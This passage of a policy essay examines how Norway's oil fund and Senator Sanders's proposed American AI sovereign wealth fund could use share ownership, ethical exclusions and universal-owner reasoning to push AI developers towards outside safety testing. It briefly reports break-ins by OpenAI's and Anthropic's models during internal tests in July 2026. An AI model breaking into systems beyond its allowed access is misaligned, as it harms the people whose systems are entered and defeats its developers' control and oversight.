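Norway can regulate what a foreign developer sells to Norwegians, but it cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. A sales ban also would not cover a model that the developer uses only internally. The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins of July 2026 happened during internal tests, before any question of selling the models in Norway arose.

Norway is also a small customer, with less than 0.1% of the world's people, but its fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Losing every Norwegian user would barely affect a developer, while a public objection from one of its largest shareholders would at least get the board's attention. Ownership may well be the best way for a rich country with few people and no leading developer of its own to influence these companies.

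Under the arm's-length rule, a Norwegian minister who feared an American AI model could not tell Norges Bank to vote for testing it. The Bank would have to decide for itself, on financial grounds, to support testing. Even then, 1.5% of the votes would have little influence, especially at a company such as Anthropic, where the founders can outvote all other shareholders on most matters.

Parliament could avoid part of this problem by adding a general aim to the mandate and leaving the Bank to apply it. The aim might be to favour independent testing of the most capable AI models wherever the cost to the fund was small. Ministers would still not choose individual votes, and publishing the aim would satisfy Principle 19. The arm's-length argument therefore supports keeping ministers out of decisions about particular companies, but it is a weak reason to exclude every non-financial aim. The fear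 of retaliation is harder to address, because American officials may not care whether a minister or a central bank cast the vote.

A fund that owns shares also cannot stay neutral, because voting for the testing proposal, voting against it and abstaining each affect the result a little. A state may still prefer that its fund vote on return alone, for the reasons in the white paper, but it should recognize that this is a policy about how much other people's safety should count.

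### Senator Sanders's opposite design

In June 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would create a public fund mainly to influence AI companies. Large AI companies would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the US Treasury 50% of every class of their stock. A developer with 1 billion shares would issue another billion. The 1% stake held by the state investor in the test case would fall to 0.5%, so existing public pension funds would pay part of the tax.

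The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. That presumably includes chipmakers such as Nvidia as well as developers. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, and only the AI business would pay. Sanders's Senate office estimates the fund's holdings at $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Paying out 5% a year would give each American just over $1,000 annually.

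The source of that money is unclear. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expected to rely on dividends, though he admitted that many AI companies make no profit. The bill's text is a little looser, providing only that payments from the fund may not require a sale.

Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a seven-member commission would run the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to one party. One seat is for someone with experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. The bill does not require this member to have expertise in AI safety, although a summary of it describes the seat as one for "AI safety expertise". A former head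 of product at an AI company could fill it after two years away from the industry.

With half the votes at each company, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority, and could pass one with the support of one other shareholder. It would also elect as many directors as its shares allowed. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders speaks of equal representation on each board. Anthropic would be an unusual case because the founders' voting power rests on one special share. Taking half of that class would apparently mean issuing a second special share to the Treasury, and the bill does not specify how the two shares would divide the votes.

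The commission's goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Investment return would matter only as far as solvency requires it. The directors it chose could put these goals ahead of the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for doing so. In the test case, they could support outside testing even if it brought no financial benefit to the developer or to anyone else's portfolio. They could record "to save lives" as their only reason, which no trustee in California or Florida could safely do. But the bill does not rank the five goals, so a commission that cared most about jobs could put them first when it voted.

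In the test case, a developer that delays a release for testing may lose sales to a rival. If the fund owned half of every developer, it could remove that fear by making them all test, which might be the most helpful thing it could do. But the bill could prevent this, because it forbids the commission to vote in any way that coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating, how companies in the same market compete, and release dates are an important part of that competition among AI developers. The American Action Forum, a centre-right research group, makes the opposite complaint, that directors with the same goals on every board would coordinate the industry despite the ban, and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce it. Both problems come from the ban's vague wording. If Congress wanted the fund to make AI safer, it would need to exempt joint safety measures explicitly.

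Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but the general idea has support well beyond Sanders. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) reported that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June favoured making AI companies hand half their stock to such a fund. President Trump has spoken of giving the public a stake in the companies. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching government ownership to officials for months.

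### Whether a public stake would raise or lower caution

People who worry about AI risk disagree about the plan for an AI sovereign wealth fund, and several have mixed views themselves. In *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad*, a discussion ScienceMon (2026) opened on an effective altruism forum, the commenter Michael Dickens thought that public ownership would weaken companies' incentive to race. Dickens also worried that it would make the public like AI more and make safety laws harder to pass, then added that the plan had "basically nothing to do with x-risk" (the risk of human extinction).

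The point about racing depends much more on votes than on money. Halving the private owners' stake halves both their gain from an early release and their loss from an accident, so the more profitable choice stays the same. In the version of the test case where testing costs the developer $1 billion more than it saves, private owners would bear $500 million instead of the full billion, and they would still vote no. They would lose the vote only because the commission held the other half of the shares and had different goals.

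The fund would also have a financial reason to oppose the tests. It would bear the other $500 million, and because it would own only AI companies, it would not share in the $5 billion of losses that testing prevents at banks, hospitals and other firms. Norway's fund, by contrast, has a broad portfolio that gives it a financial reason to want the tests, and its mandate allows only financial reasons. The American commission would have to keep choosing safety at the expense of its own fund and the payments voters received from it.

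Hamilton Nolan, a labour journalist, thinks voters would not allow it. He argues in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous* that the payments would teach Americans to think as investors, who would then put up with job losses and even dangerous superintelligence for the sake of profits. One round of testing would not provoke that opposition, because its $500 million cost is about $1.50 per American. A long pause in AI development might. If the pause halved the companies' share prices, the annual payment would fall from about $1,000 to $500, and a politician who proposed the pause would have to defend that cut. Dickens guessed that people would dislike AI even while profiting from it, and suggested comparing the views of Americans with and without retirement accounts, but noted that differences in wealth would confound the comparison.

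Government officials might change their minds along with the voters. The data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and the security expert Bruce Schneier expect a state that owns AI shares to remove regulations and suppress competition to protect the shares' value. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they would rather tax the companies and build publicly run AI models to compete with them. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute makes a similar objection from the other side of politics. *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* (Leddy) reports his view that the government cannot stay neutral towards companies that it owns, regulates, buys from and may have to prosecute.

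Another commenter in the forum discussion, Matrice Jacobine, called this argument very weak because the American economy already depends on AI companies doing well. Jacobine also suggested that a pause might help the companies financially, since training ever larger models keeps them from making a profit. The first point has some merit, as any government already has reason to fear a crash in AI shares. The second is doubtful, because investors value these companies largely for the models they have yet to build.

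Both sides cite Norway. Sanders and Schneier say that its fund's oil shares have held the country back on climate, while Jacobine sees no sign that oil funds have stopped Norway from taking the green transition seriously. Neither argument is very convincing, because Norway's dependence on oil comes mainly from its own fields and from the state's two-thirds stake in Equinor, the national oil company. The state holds that stake outside the fund, which invests only abroad. Norway is therefore better evidence about states that depend on an industry for income than about states that own shares in one, although the Sanders plan, with its annual payments, would move the United States some way towards depending on AI for income.

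A government that held shares in AI companies without using the votes would gain a reason to protect their profits but no new power to restrain them. That may be why some of the companies like the idea. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, among other things. Senator Sanders wants more than Altman has proposed, including the public's ability to "say no" to harmful developments, so the companies' interest in a public fund is poor evidence of how they would behave under a fund like Sanders's.

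Jacobine's main worry was that the fund could put AI under the control of a small group close to the president. The bill guards against this with five-year terms, lists of candidates from Congress and a rule that the president may remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But when one party holds the White House and both houses of Congress, its leaders would write the lists, choose from them and confirm the nominees. If those leaders' top priority were beating China to more powerful AI, four of the seven commissioners could vote half the shares of every American developer in favor of faster development.

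## Norway's ethics rules and the size of technology companies

In 2004 the Norwegian state adopted ethical guidelines that kept its fund out of certain companies, however well their shares were doing. Managers at other sovereign funds would have to wait for their own states to make this kind of decision. In November 2025 Norway stopped all new exclusions, largely because the finance minister feared that the guidelines would soon force the fund to sell its shares in one of the largest American technology companies, several of which build advanced AI.

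### How the fund excluded companies

Some of the criteria barred the fund from owning companies that made certain products, such as tobacco or weapons whose normal use violates fundamental humanitarian principles. Hans Petter Graver, the law professor who led the committee that proposed the guidelines, notes in *Atomspagaten* (2026) that the list of such weapons has included nuclear weapons from the start.

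The fund could also drop a company for its conduct if there was an unacceptable risk that it was contributing to or responsible for serious wrongs such as human rights abuses, severe environmental damage or gross corruption.

In 2016 Norway added one criterion for coal and another for greenhouse gas emissions. Under the coal criterion, the fund can exclude a company that mines more than 20 million tonnes a year or has more than 10,000 megawatts of coal-fired capacity. It has excluded over 70 companies on this basis. The emissions criterion covers "unacceptably high" emissions but sets no threshold. The fund has excluded only four companies under it, all Canadian, according to Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*.

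An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and published its recommendations, while Norges Bank made the decisions, according to the Council's website. The Bank could exclude a company or place it under observation. A company could avoid these measures by changing its conduct. In its response to an earlier review of the guidelines, the Council wrote that its assessment depended partly on whether a company was willing to reduce the risk of new violations.

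Exclusion does little direct damage to a large company. Norway's fund typically owns about 1.5% of a listed company, other investors buy the shares it sells, and the company's customers keep buying from it. The damage is mostly to its reputation. Investors in other countries use the Council's recommendations as a reference, according to LO, Norway's largest trade union confederation, so one exclusion can lead to others. The fund therefore has most of its leverage before it sells, while the company can still avoid that damage and the fund can still vote its shares.

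When Norges Bank formally excludes a company, the company also drops out of the fund's benchmark. If the shares then rise, the fund still loses the return, but the loss doesn't count against its managers.

### Gaza, Caterpillar and the suspension

In August 2025, during an election campaign, the newspaper Aftenposten reported that the fund had invested in a company that maintained bombers used in Gaza. The leader of the Socialist Left Party, whose support the Labour government needed, refused to negotiate a budget until the fund sold its shares in several companies. On 25 August the fund announced that it was divesting from five Israeli companies and Caterpillar, an American manufacturer whose bulldozers had demolished homes in Gaza. The US government immediately objected strongly (Wergeland and Lydersen 2026, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*).

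The fund dropped Caterpillar, which sells construction machines to almost anyone, because of what one customer did with them. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister and a former head of NATO, saw an imminent danger that the same reasoning would also push the fund out of a big American technology company. *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026) reports that he said this would conflict with the fund's purpose as a broad global index fund. His worry was reasonable on its own terms, because technology companies also sell general-purpose products, such as cloud computing and AI models, to armed forces.

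Parliament asked for a review on 4 November 2025. Three days later the government appointed a committee and issued temporary guidelines, which the Ministry of Finance describes in *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). Under the guidelines, the Council still monitors the fund's companies, but it cannot recommend excluding a company or placing it under observation, and the Bank cannot decide to do either. Instead, the Council gives the Bank the names of companies to talk to. The Bank can vote, hold talks and sell shares within its ordinary investment mandate.

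LO reports that the Council can still recommend lifting old exclusions, so the list can get shorter but not longer. LO calls the change the most extensive since 2004. Council member Cecilie Hellestveit, an international lawyer, resigned over it after eleven years.

Norges Bank's governor, Ida Wolden Bache, made the case for a rethink in February 2026. She said some ways of managing the fund might strengthen confidence in it at home "while weakening its position and investment opportunities abroad", according to Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*.

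### What the Gjedrem committee proposed

The committee delivered its 430-page report, *Responsible Financial Management* (NOU 2026: 11), on 15 October 2026. Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, chaired the committee, and its nine members included Alexander Cappelen, an economist at the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH). NHH's summary, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), describes two ethical obligations for the fund. It should contribute to the welfare of present and future generations by being a responsible financial investor. It should also seek to avoid companies that pose an unacceptable risk of contributing to, or being responsible for, serious breaches of ethical standards.

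Parliament had unanimously recognised two similar aims in 2021 and called them equally important. Tveitdal reports that the committee would let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases, because extensive exclusions could narrow the fund's opportunities and weaken its long-term return. The new wording, "seek to avoid", also leaves the fund more room to keep shares in companies that cause or contribute to serious violations. In January 2026 the fund's expert council still described the rule as one under which the fund "shall not" be invested in such companies (Ekspertrådet (2026)).

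| | Until November 2025 | Temporary rules | Committee's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council on Ethics | Recommends exclusion or observation | Names companies for talks | Assesses the risk but recommends no measure |
| Norges Bank | Decides on exclusion | Talks and votes, but makes no new exclusions | Chooses the measure, normally trying to influence the company first |
| Makers of nuclear weapons | Barred | Barred | Allowed if based in the US, Britain or France |

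Under the proposal, the Bank could still exclude a company if talks and votes failed. NHH reports that the public would learn which companies the Bank had excluded and why, but Tollersrud reports that the Council's advice to the Bank would be secret. The public would therefore not learn when the Council had found a serious risk and the Bank had decided to keep the shares, which could easily happen with a large AI company.

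The committee also proposed that selling a generic product, such as a bulldozer, should not normally lead to exclusion when a customer uses it for serious abuses. Such a rule would probably have kept Caterpillar in the fund in 2025. It would also protect most AI developers whose customers use a chatbot for fraud or surveillance. It applies poorly to the July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because no customer was involved.

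The ban on investing in companies involved in nuclear weapons would remain, except for companies based in countries that are allied with Norway and recognised as nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The fund could then invest in Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems again. The committee cited the worse security situation and NATO's reliance on nuclear deterrence. Stoltenberg called it "a paradox" that Norway belongs to NATO while its pension fund can't own the companies behind the alliance's deterrent.

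### The reception in Norway

The nuclear exception drew most of the anger. The Greens called it "completely crazy" and the Liberals called it "enormously problematic", according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). Fawzi Warsame, who leads Labour's own youth wing, said that Norway could not count on earning money "at the risk of wiping out humanity". The Red Cross called the proposal a life-threatening signal, according to *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (Teknisk Ukeblad, 2026). The right-wing Progress Party welcomed the proposal and said the fund should not be an instrument of foreign policy.

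Hellestveit's criticism concerns the division of roles. She says that the open model worked for 20 years, and she has written a pamphlet arguing that it was also good business, according to Yttredal (2026), in *Hvorfor bytte ut et vinnerlag?*. The Financial Times commentator Martin Sandbu warns that weakening the Council invites interests in Norway and abroad to put more pressure on the authorities. That seems right, because a government can tell Washington that it had no part in an exclusion recommendation that an independent body made in public. If the Bank alone weighs ethics, return and foreign anger in private, everyone with a complaint will know to take it to the Bank.

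The committee replies that the old model had already failed under pressure. Parliament suspended it after one election campaign and one case involving an American manufacturer. Gjedrem argued that a clear framework with broad support would help the public trust the fund, and that the Bank should soon have all its tools back. A weaker rule that stays in force could protect more people than a strict one that politicians suspend once it has serious consequences. But that depends on whether the Bank would ever exclude a major company.

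The report now goes out for consultation, and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said that the government would then form its own view and make a proposal. Skurdal (2026), in *Slaget står i Ap*, expects the main fight to take place inside the Labour Party, because much of the trade union movement and the party's youth wing oppose the plan. The Greens and the Socialist Left, which Labour relies on to pass its budgets, also oppose it. But Labour could pass the changes with the Conservatives and Progress instead, since the three parties together have a majority in parliament. The temporary rules apply until a new framework replaces them.

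### Too big to exclude

Roger Schjerva, who works for the public affairs firm Rud Pedersen, thinks the largest technology companies would be nearly safe from exclusion under the proposal. Norges Bank would have to consider whether an exclusion left the fund broad, global and diversified. The committee did not say how large a company must be before this consideration counts. Schjerva (2026), in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, calls the result "too big to exclude" because exclusion, the fund's strongest ethical tool, would become harder to use as a company's share of the market grew, and large companies would face a different standard from small ones.

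The committee's mandate had also included a warning that a fund unable to own the world's largest companies would struggle to remain a global index fund. The harm from excluding one company depends partly on its weight in the fund's shares. The effect on the return from those shares is the company's weight multiplied by the gap between its return and that of the other shares. The fund holds about $1.7 trillion in shares. If a company with a weight of 0.2% beats the rest by 60 percentage points over several years, leaving it out costs about $2 billion. With a weight of 5%, the cost is about $50 billion, or 2% of the whole fund.

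By the same calculation, if the large company trails the rest by 60 points, excluding it saves the fund $50 billion. A bigger weight increases how much the fund could gain or lose by excluding a company, but it doesn't help predict which will happen. Politically the two outcomes are very different, because voters will hear about the $50 billion that the fund missed, while nobody will thank a minister for avoiding a loss.

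Norges Bank (2026) examined the concentration of the index in a letter to the finance ministry on 1 September. Concentration has risen, mainly because of American companies and expectations about AI, although it reached similar levels in the 1980s and around 2000. The Bank advised against capping the weight of any company, sector or country. It found that since 1994, a lower cap on individual companies has consistently given a lower return than a higher cap or none. An exclusion is in effect a cap of zero, so this is evidence that excluding the biggest companies can reduce returns.

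But this evidence comes from a period in which the biggest companies did extremely well. The Bank also notes that American concentration peaked in the late 1960s and the early 2000s, and that about a decade of weak returns followed each time. With so few peaks to study, it draws no firm conclusion about future returns. An investor who excluded one of the biggest companies at the top of a boom might, by luck, have earned more.

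The diversification argument for protecting the largest companies is weaker than it sounds, because excluding just one of them can make the fund more diversified by one of the Bank's own measures. That measure is the effective number of companies, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. In an index where ten giants have 3% each and 7,000 smaller companies share the remaining 70% equally, the effective number is about 110. If the fund drops one giant and spreads the money across the other companies in proportion to their weights, the number rises to about 115, although the fund becomes less broad and its return will differ more from the market's.

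The technology companies' size is a better argument against excluding all of them than against excluding one. The Bank writes that many of the largest companies depend on the same things, including returns on AI infrastructure, American regulation and access to advanced chips. They may also share an ethical fault. If the Council found that releasing models without outside tests was unacceptable at one developer, it would have to look at the others, and the fund could lose Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic together. Around a third of the fund's shares are in technology, so losing a large part of that would change what kind of fund it is.

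Exclusion is also imprecise when a company has many businesses. The Bank says a cap would apply to a legal entity and not to the underlying risk, and an exclusion has the same defect. If the fund dropped Alphabet over its AI models, it would have to drop the search engine and YouTube too. Dropping Anthropic would remove little except AI, but the fund would still own part of it through Alphabet and Amazon, which have both invested in it.

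The cost of excluding Anthropic could also grow as more of its shares become freely tradable. The benchmark counts only shares that can trade freely, and Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of them at its listing, about 5% of its total value. If only those counted, a 1.5% holding would be worth $1.2 billion, or 0.05% of the fund. Once nearly all the shares can trade, the same percentage would be worth about $22 billion, close to 1% of the fund. Excluding a newly listed developer would therefore cost Norway much less than excluding an established one, but Norway would have had the least time to investigate the company or persuade it to change.

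Waiting for a disaster before selling would not help either. The Bank says the fund is too large to sell quickly in a crisis and will often have taken its losses before it can act.

### The threat of retaliation

A company's nationality may matter more than its size. Caterpillar was far from being among the largest companies in the index, but the US government still reacted to its exclusion. Schjerva reports that the committee used this case to show how exclusions can provoke political countermeasures and, at worst, threaten the fund's access to markets. He objects that the Bank would be showing foreign governments that pressure works. They might never have to carry out a threat if the Bank believed it. Companies from powerful countries would then have protection that companies from small countries lack.

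The committee has grounds for concern. According to the Bank's letter, the fund's expert council warned in January that political conflict could, in the most extreme case, bring higher taxes, regulatory intervention or even confiscation. A fund with more than half its money in one country has good reason to care what that country's government thinks. The Bank adds that financial and non-financial risk are harder to separate when returns depend so heavily on politics.

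Schjerva's objection is still the stronger one for AI. The leading American developers are large, matter to national security and have allies in government, so the consideration would favour them almost every time. It would also weaken the committee's preferred method, because a developer that knows the Bank won't sell has less reason to listen when the Bank asks for outside tests. The Bank could still vote against the directors, but that would achieve little at Anthropic.

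### Whether any criterion covers a catastrophe that has not happened

Suppose an AI developer has harmed nobody and breaks no law, but is building a model that has a small chance of killing a great many people. The old weapons criterion would probably not apply, because a general-purpose model is not a weapon and its normal use is writing code or answering questions, even if a terrorist could use it to design a virus.

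The conduct criteria come closer because they refer to an unacceptable *risk*, so in principle the Council could act before any harm occurred. In practice, the natural evidence of future violations was past ones, which a developer with a clean record lacks. Treaties and case law establish human rights abuse and corruption as wrongs, but they don't yet do the same for creating a small chance of an enormous accident. The old guidelines did have a clause for other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms, and someone could argue that risking millions of lives is one. That would be a bold case for the Council to bring, and under the committee's plan its advice would be secret.

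International standards may offer a better route. Stoltenberg has told LO that the new framework, planned for 2027, will rest on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD's guidelines for companies (LO, 2026). The UN principles expect companies to look for potential harm to human rights as well as actual harm, and to prevent it. A developer that released its most capable models without serious testing would arguably fail that duty. The Council could check for this missing precaution today, without having to predict a disaster.

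The ban on nuclear weapons makers is the best precedent for acting on what a product could do. No army has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the fund could exclude a company that had done nothing illegal. Graver writes that disarmament policy is based on the assumption that every increase in the number of these weapons, and their active use as a deterrent, raises the risk that someone will use them. People who worry about advanced AI reason in much the same way about each more capable model.

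However, a nuclear weapon that destroys a city works as designed, while an AI catastrophe would result from accident or misuse. Experts also disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, whereas the destructive power of a warhead is undisputed.

Norway also had a settled policy on nuclear weapons long before it had a fund. Graver's committee relied on this policy in 2003, in a passage quoted in Skurdal's *Politisering av fondet* (2026). The committee accepted that the nuclear powers could hold their weapons without breaching international law, but noted that Norway had banned them from its territory in peacetime and supported disarmament for decades. Avoiding the manufacturers was consistent with that record. Norway has no comparable policy against building very capable AI models, so a fund that excluded their developers would be acting before the state had set a policy.

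The proposed exception would make the precedent less useful. An American warhead can kill as many people as a Chinese one, so the new rule would depend on who holds the weapon and whether Norway benefits from it. That is defensible, because allied weapons may deter an attack on Norway. But people already argue similarly that the world is safer if American companies stay ahead in AI. If Norway wrote an AI criterion with the same exception, the fund might have to sell Alibaba and could keep Microsoft, regardless of what either company did about testing.

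Any new criterion would probably work best if it resembled the one for coal, whose clear numerical limits led to more than 70 exclusions, while the vague climate criterion led to four. Parliament could, for example, require outside tests of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The Council could check compliance fairly easily, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Developers that agreed to the tests would stay in the fund, so Norway would lose no investments unless companies refused. If all the largest developers refused, Norway would have to decide whether it was prepared to sell its shares in them.

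## The argument from owning the whole market

Selling an AI developer's shares does little to protect a large fund from an accident at that developer, because the fund would still own shares in the banks, utilities and shops that the accident damaged. Such a fund is called a universal owner, an investor large and diversified enough to own shares across the whole economy and bear many of the costs companies impose on each other. Several legal scholars argue that a universal owner has a purely financial reason to make companies stop imposing those costs. If they are right, a trustee could vote for a safety measure that loses the developer money and still be pursuing the fund's return.

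### How the idea developed

The term "universal owner" entered debates about corporate governance in the 1990s, as the Columbia law professor Jeffrey Gordon recounts in *Systematic Stewardship* (2022). Robert Monks and Nell Minow wrote in 1996 that pension funds could care about reducing pollution and retraining workers, which the owner of a single company would see as costs that made the company less competitive. James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the idea in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), which described universal owners as having a growing role in shaping public policy. The law professor Madison Condon applied it to climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), arguing that an investor who owns the whole portfolio "should be motivated to curtail those externalities at the source".

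Gordon bases his version on standard investment theory. An investor can remove most idiosyncratic risk, the risk specific to a single company, by owning many companies. Systematic risk affects nearly all companies at once, so diversifying doesn't remove it. Gordon concludes that index funds mostly waste their effort when they try to improve single companies, and should use their votes to lower systematic risk.

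Gordon gives the example of a large bank whose activist shareholders want it to take bigger risks. Those risks might raise the bank's share price, but if the bank failed, it could cause losses across an index fund's whole portfolio, as bank failures did in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. The fund may therefore do better by siding with the cautious management. Gordon lists climate change, financial instability and social instability as systematic risks. He does not mention AI, but an AI accident that damaged many industries at once would fit his definition.

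### The argument step by step

1. The fund holds a slice of the whole market.
2. Some companies impose costs on others.
3. Those costs lower the fund's total return by more than the companies responsible gain.
4. The fund can reduce the costs at an acceptable price.
5. Loyalty and prudence therefore permit the fund to act, or even require it to.

The last step also assumes that the law judges trustees by the return of the whole fund rather than of each holding.

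### A worked example

Suppose a $100 billion pension fund holds $15 billion in AI developers. A safety measure, such as outside testing of every major model, would cut the developers' value by 2%, which costs the fund $300 million. It would also lower the chance of an accident that would cost the whole fund 30%, or $30 billion. If Δp is the reduction in that chance, supporting the measure pays when

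Δp × $30 billion > $0.3 billion.

The fund breaks even if testing cuts the chance of the accident by 1 percentage point. If testing cut it from 5% to 3%, the fund would avoid an expected loss of $600 million and come out $300 million ahead.

An investor who owned only the developers and faced the same 30% loss would need a reduction of 6.7 percentage points, because 2% divided by 30% is 6.7%. With a reduction of 2 points, the pension fund should vote yes and the specialist should vote no, even though they agree about the facts and both want to make money.

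The fund's threshold is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Reduction in the chance of an accident needed to break even |
| --- | --- |
| Original example | 1.0 point |
| Developers are 5% of the fund | 0.3 points |
| Developers are 30% of the fund | 2.0 points |
| The accident costs the fund 10%, not 30% | 3.0 points |
| The measure also cuts the rest of the fund's value by 0.5% | 2.4 points |
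| The measure also cuts the rest of the fund's value by 2% | 6.7 points |

As AI developers become a larger part of the market, the universal owner's interests move closer to the specialist's. The example may also exaggerate the gap between them, because an accident would probably hit the developers' own shares hardest. If those shares fell by 90%, the specialist would need a reduction of only 2.2 points.

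On the other hand, most pension funds would rather avoid a single 30% loss than an equally likely series of small losses with the same total. Gordon's argument is about risk-adjusted return, so it takes this preference into account. A fund that counted each dollar of a disastrous loss as $1.50 would break even at about 0.7 points.

One fund's vote will rarely decide the outcome, but this doesn't change how the fund should vote. Let q be the amount by which the fund's support raises the chance that the developers adopt the measure. The expected gain from that support is

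q × (Δp × $30 billion − $0.3 billion).

Because q multiplies both the benefit and the cost, a small q shrinks the gain but cannot turn it into a loss. The size of q matters when the fund spends money on persuasion. With a reduction of 2 points, the part in brackets is worth $300 million, so a $3 million campaign pays only if it raises the chance of adoption by more than 1 percentage point. Voting costs almost nothing, so the fund should vote yes even where a campaign would waste money.

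### How much of the harm reaches the fund

The fullest critique is *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023), by the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita. It examines whether BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, have enough reason to fight climate change. His term "portfolio primacy" means maximising the value of a whole portfolio even at the expense of some companies in it.

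Tallarita points out that no fund owns the whole economy. Index funds hold large listed companies, so they have no financial reason to care about costs that fall on small firms or households. Some harms from AI could also fall outside their portfolios. If criminals used a model to empty pensioners' savings accounts, the victims might lose billions without any effect on share prices.

The funds are also much more exposed to some countries than to others. Tallarita traced where the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds, which together managed $1.4 trillion, earned their revenue. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people and produce 15% of its output, but they accounted for only 8% of the revenue. An AI accident in Lagos would therefore cost these funds much less than the same accident in Chicago.

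A public pension fund is somewhat more exposed than Tallarita's index funds, because damage to small businesses and household incomes in its own state would reduce the taxes that back its pensions. But this added exposure is largely limited to that state.

Discounting future benefits weakens this argument more for climate than for AI. Suppose a measure taken in 2023 would bring the world's companies a benefit of $1 trillion in 2150. Tallarita calculates that an owner of 1% of the global economy would pay up to $809 million for it at a discount rate of 2% a year, which is close to what experts recommend for climate damage. At 7%, which is closer to the stock market's rate, the same owner would pay no more than $2 million. If the benefit arrived in five years, the owner would pay about $9.1 billion at 2% and $7.1 billion at 7%. Discounting therefore does little to weaken the argument for people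 who expect an AI disaster within a few years.

Gordon supports stewardship across the portfolio but doubts the more ambitious claims made for universal owners. He objects that the people a fund invests for have interests apart from their investments, and that share ownership is very unequal. This problem is acute for a public fund. If AI let companies replace half their office staff, profits and the portfolio's value might rise while many of the fund's own members lost their jobs.

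### What the fund loses if AI arrives later

Companies also create benefits for others that don't appear in their own accounts. A model that helps a drug company find medicines faster may raise the value of that company's shares by much more than the developer charges. A universal owner shares in this gain, so it loses more than the specialist when a safety measure slows AI down. In the table's last row, the measure costs the developers and the rest of the portfolio 2% each, so the universal owner needs the same 6.7 points as the specialist and no longer has a special interest in safety.

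This is a more serious objection for AI than for climate, since many investors expect AI to raise profits in almost every industry. But the objection grows with the length of the delay, so universal ownership is a much better argument for a few weeks of testing than for a long pause. Suppose AI will add 10%, or $8.5 billion, to the value of the fund's other holdings. At a discount rate of 7%, waiting one more month for that gain costs about $50 million, which raises the threshold only from 1 point to about 1.2. Waiting five years costs about $2.4 billion and raises it to more than 9 points, even if the developers lose no more than 2%.

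### Whether owners can change what companies do

Many people in finance believe large investors can change companies' behaviour. Tallarita cites a survey in which 861 finance academics, professionals, regulators and policy economists named the three most important forces pushing companies to cut emissions. Institutional investors were included by 48% of all respondents and 56% of those in the private sector. The survey measured opinion, so it provides little evidence of whether emissions fell as a result of investor pressure.

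Tallarita's evidence on ownership is less encouraging. He examined the 253 oil, gas and coal companies in the FTSE Global All Cap, one of the broadest share indexes. Insiders held more than 5% of the shares in two-thirds of these companies. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, insiders held more than 20% in 94% of them. Outside shareholders who disagree with such insiders can do little about it.

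AI developers have similar owners. At Anthropic and Meta, founders can outvote all other shareholders on most matters, so q is close to zero there unless the fund can persuade them. OpenAI is still private. The argument is therefore stronger for the test case than for most of the companies that matter.

Funds have moved whole markets before. According to PRI, the investor network behind the United Nations-supported Principles for Responsible Investment, the Philippine stock market fell 3.3% in a day when CalPERS decided to pull out of the country over its legal treatment of foreign investors. The government opened negotiations with the fund and changed the law two years later. An AI developer worth $1.5 trillion is much harder to influence than a small market that needs foreign money.

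The best-known American example is the oil company Exxon, which lost three board seats to a challenger that several pension funds supported, partly because the board had given too little attention to climate risk. In *When Fiduciaries Collide*, Paul Rissman, a co-founder of the advocacy group Rights CoLab, treats this as a possible model for owners worried about economy-wide risks, but he acknowledges that activist investors make their money when the target's own shares go up. Some of Exxon's shareholders may have voted for change because they thought the company was badly run. Their votes would then reflect ordinary concern for one company's value, as Tallarita says of investors who want emissions cut because they expect new regulation.

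Even when owners could change a company, each has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose the $3 million campaign would raise the chance of adoption by half a percentage point. One fund would gain $1.5 million on average, so it should not pay for the campaign alone. Ten similar funds would gain $15 million between them, so they should share the cost, but each would be better off if the other nine paid. Free-riding is therefore more of a problem for research and campaigns than for votes.

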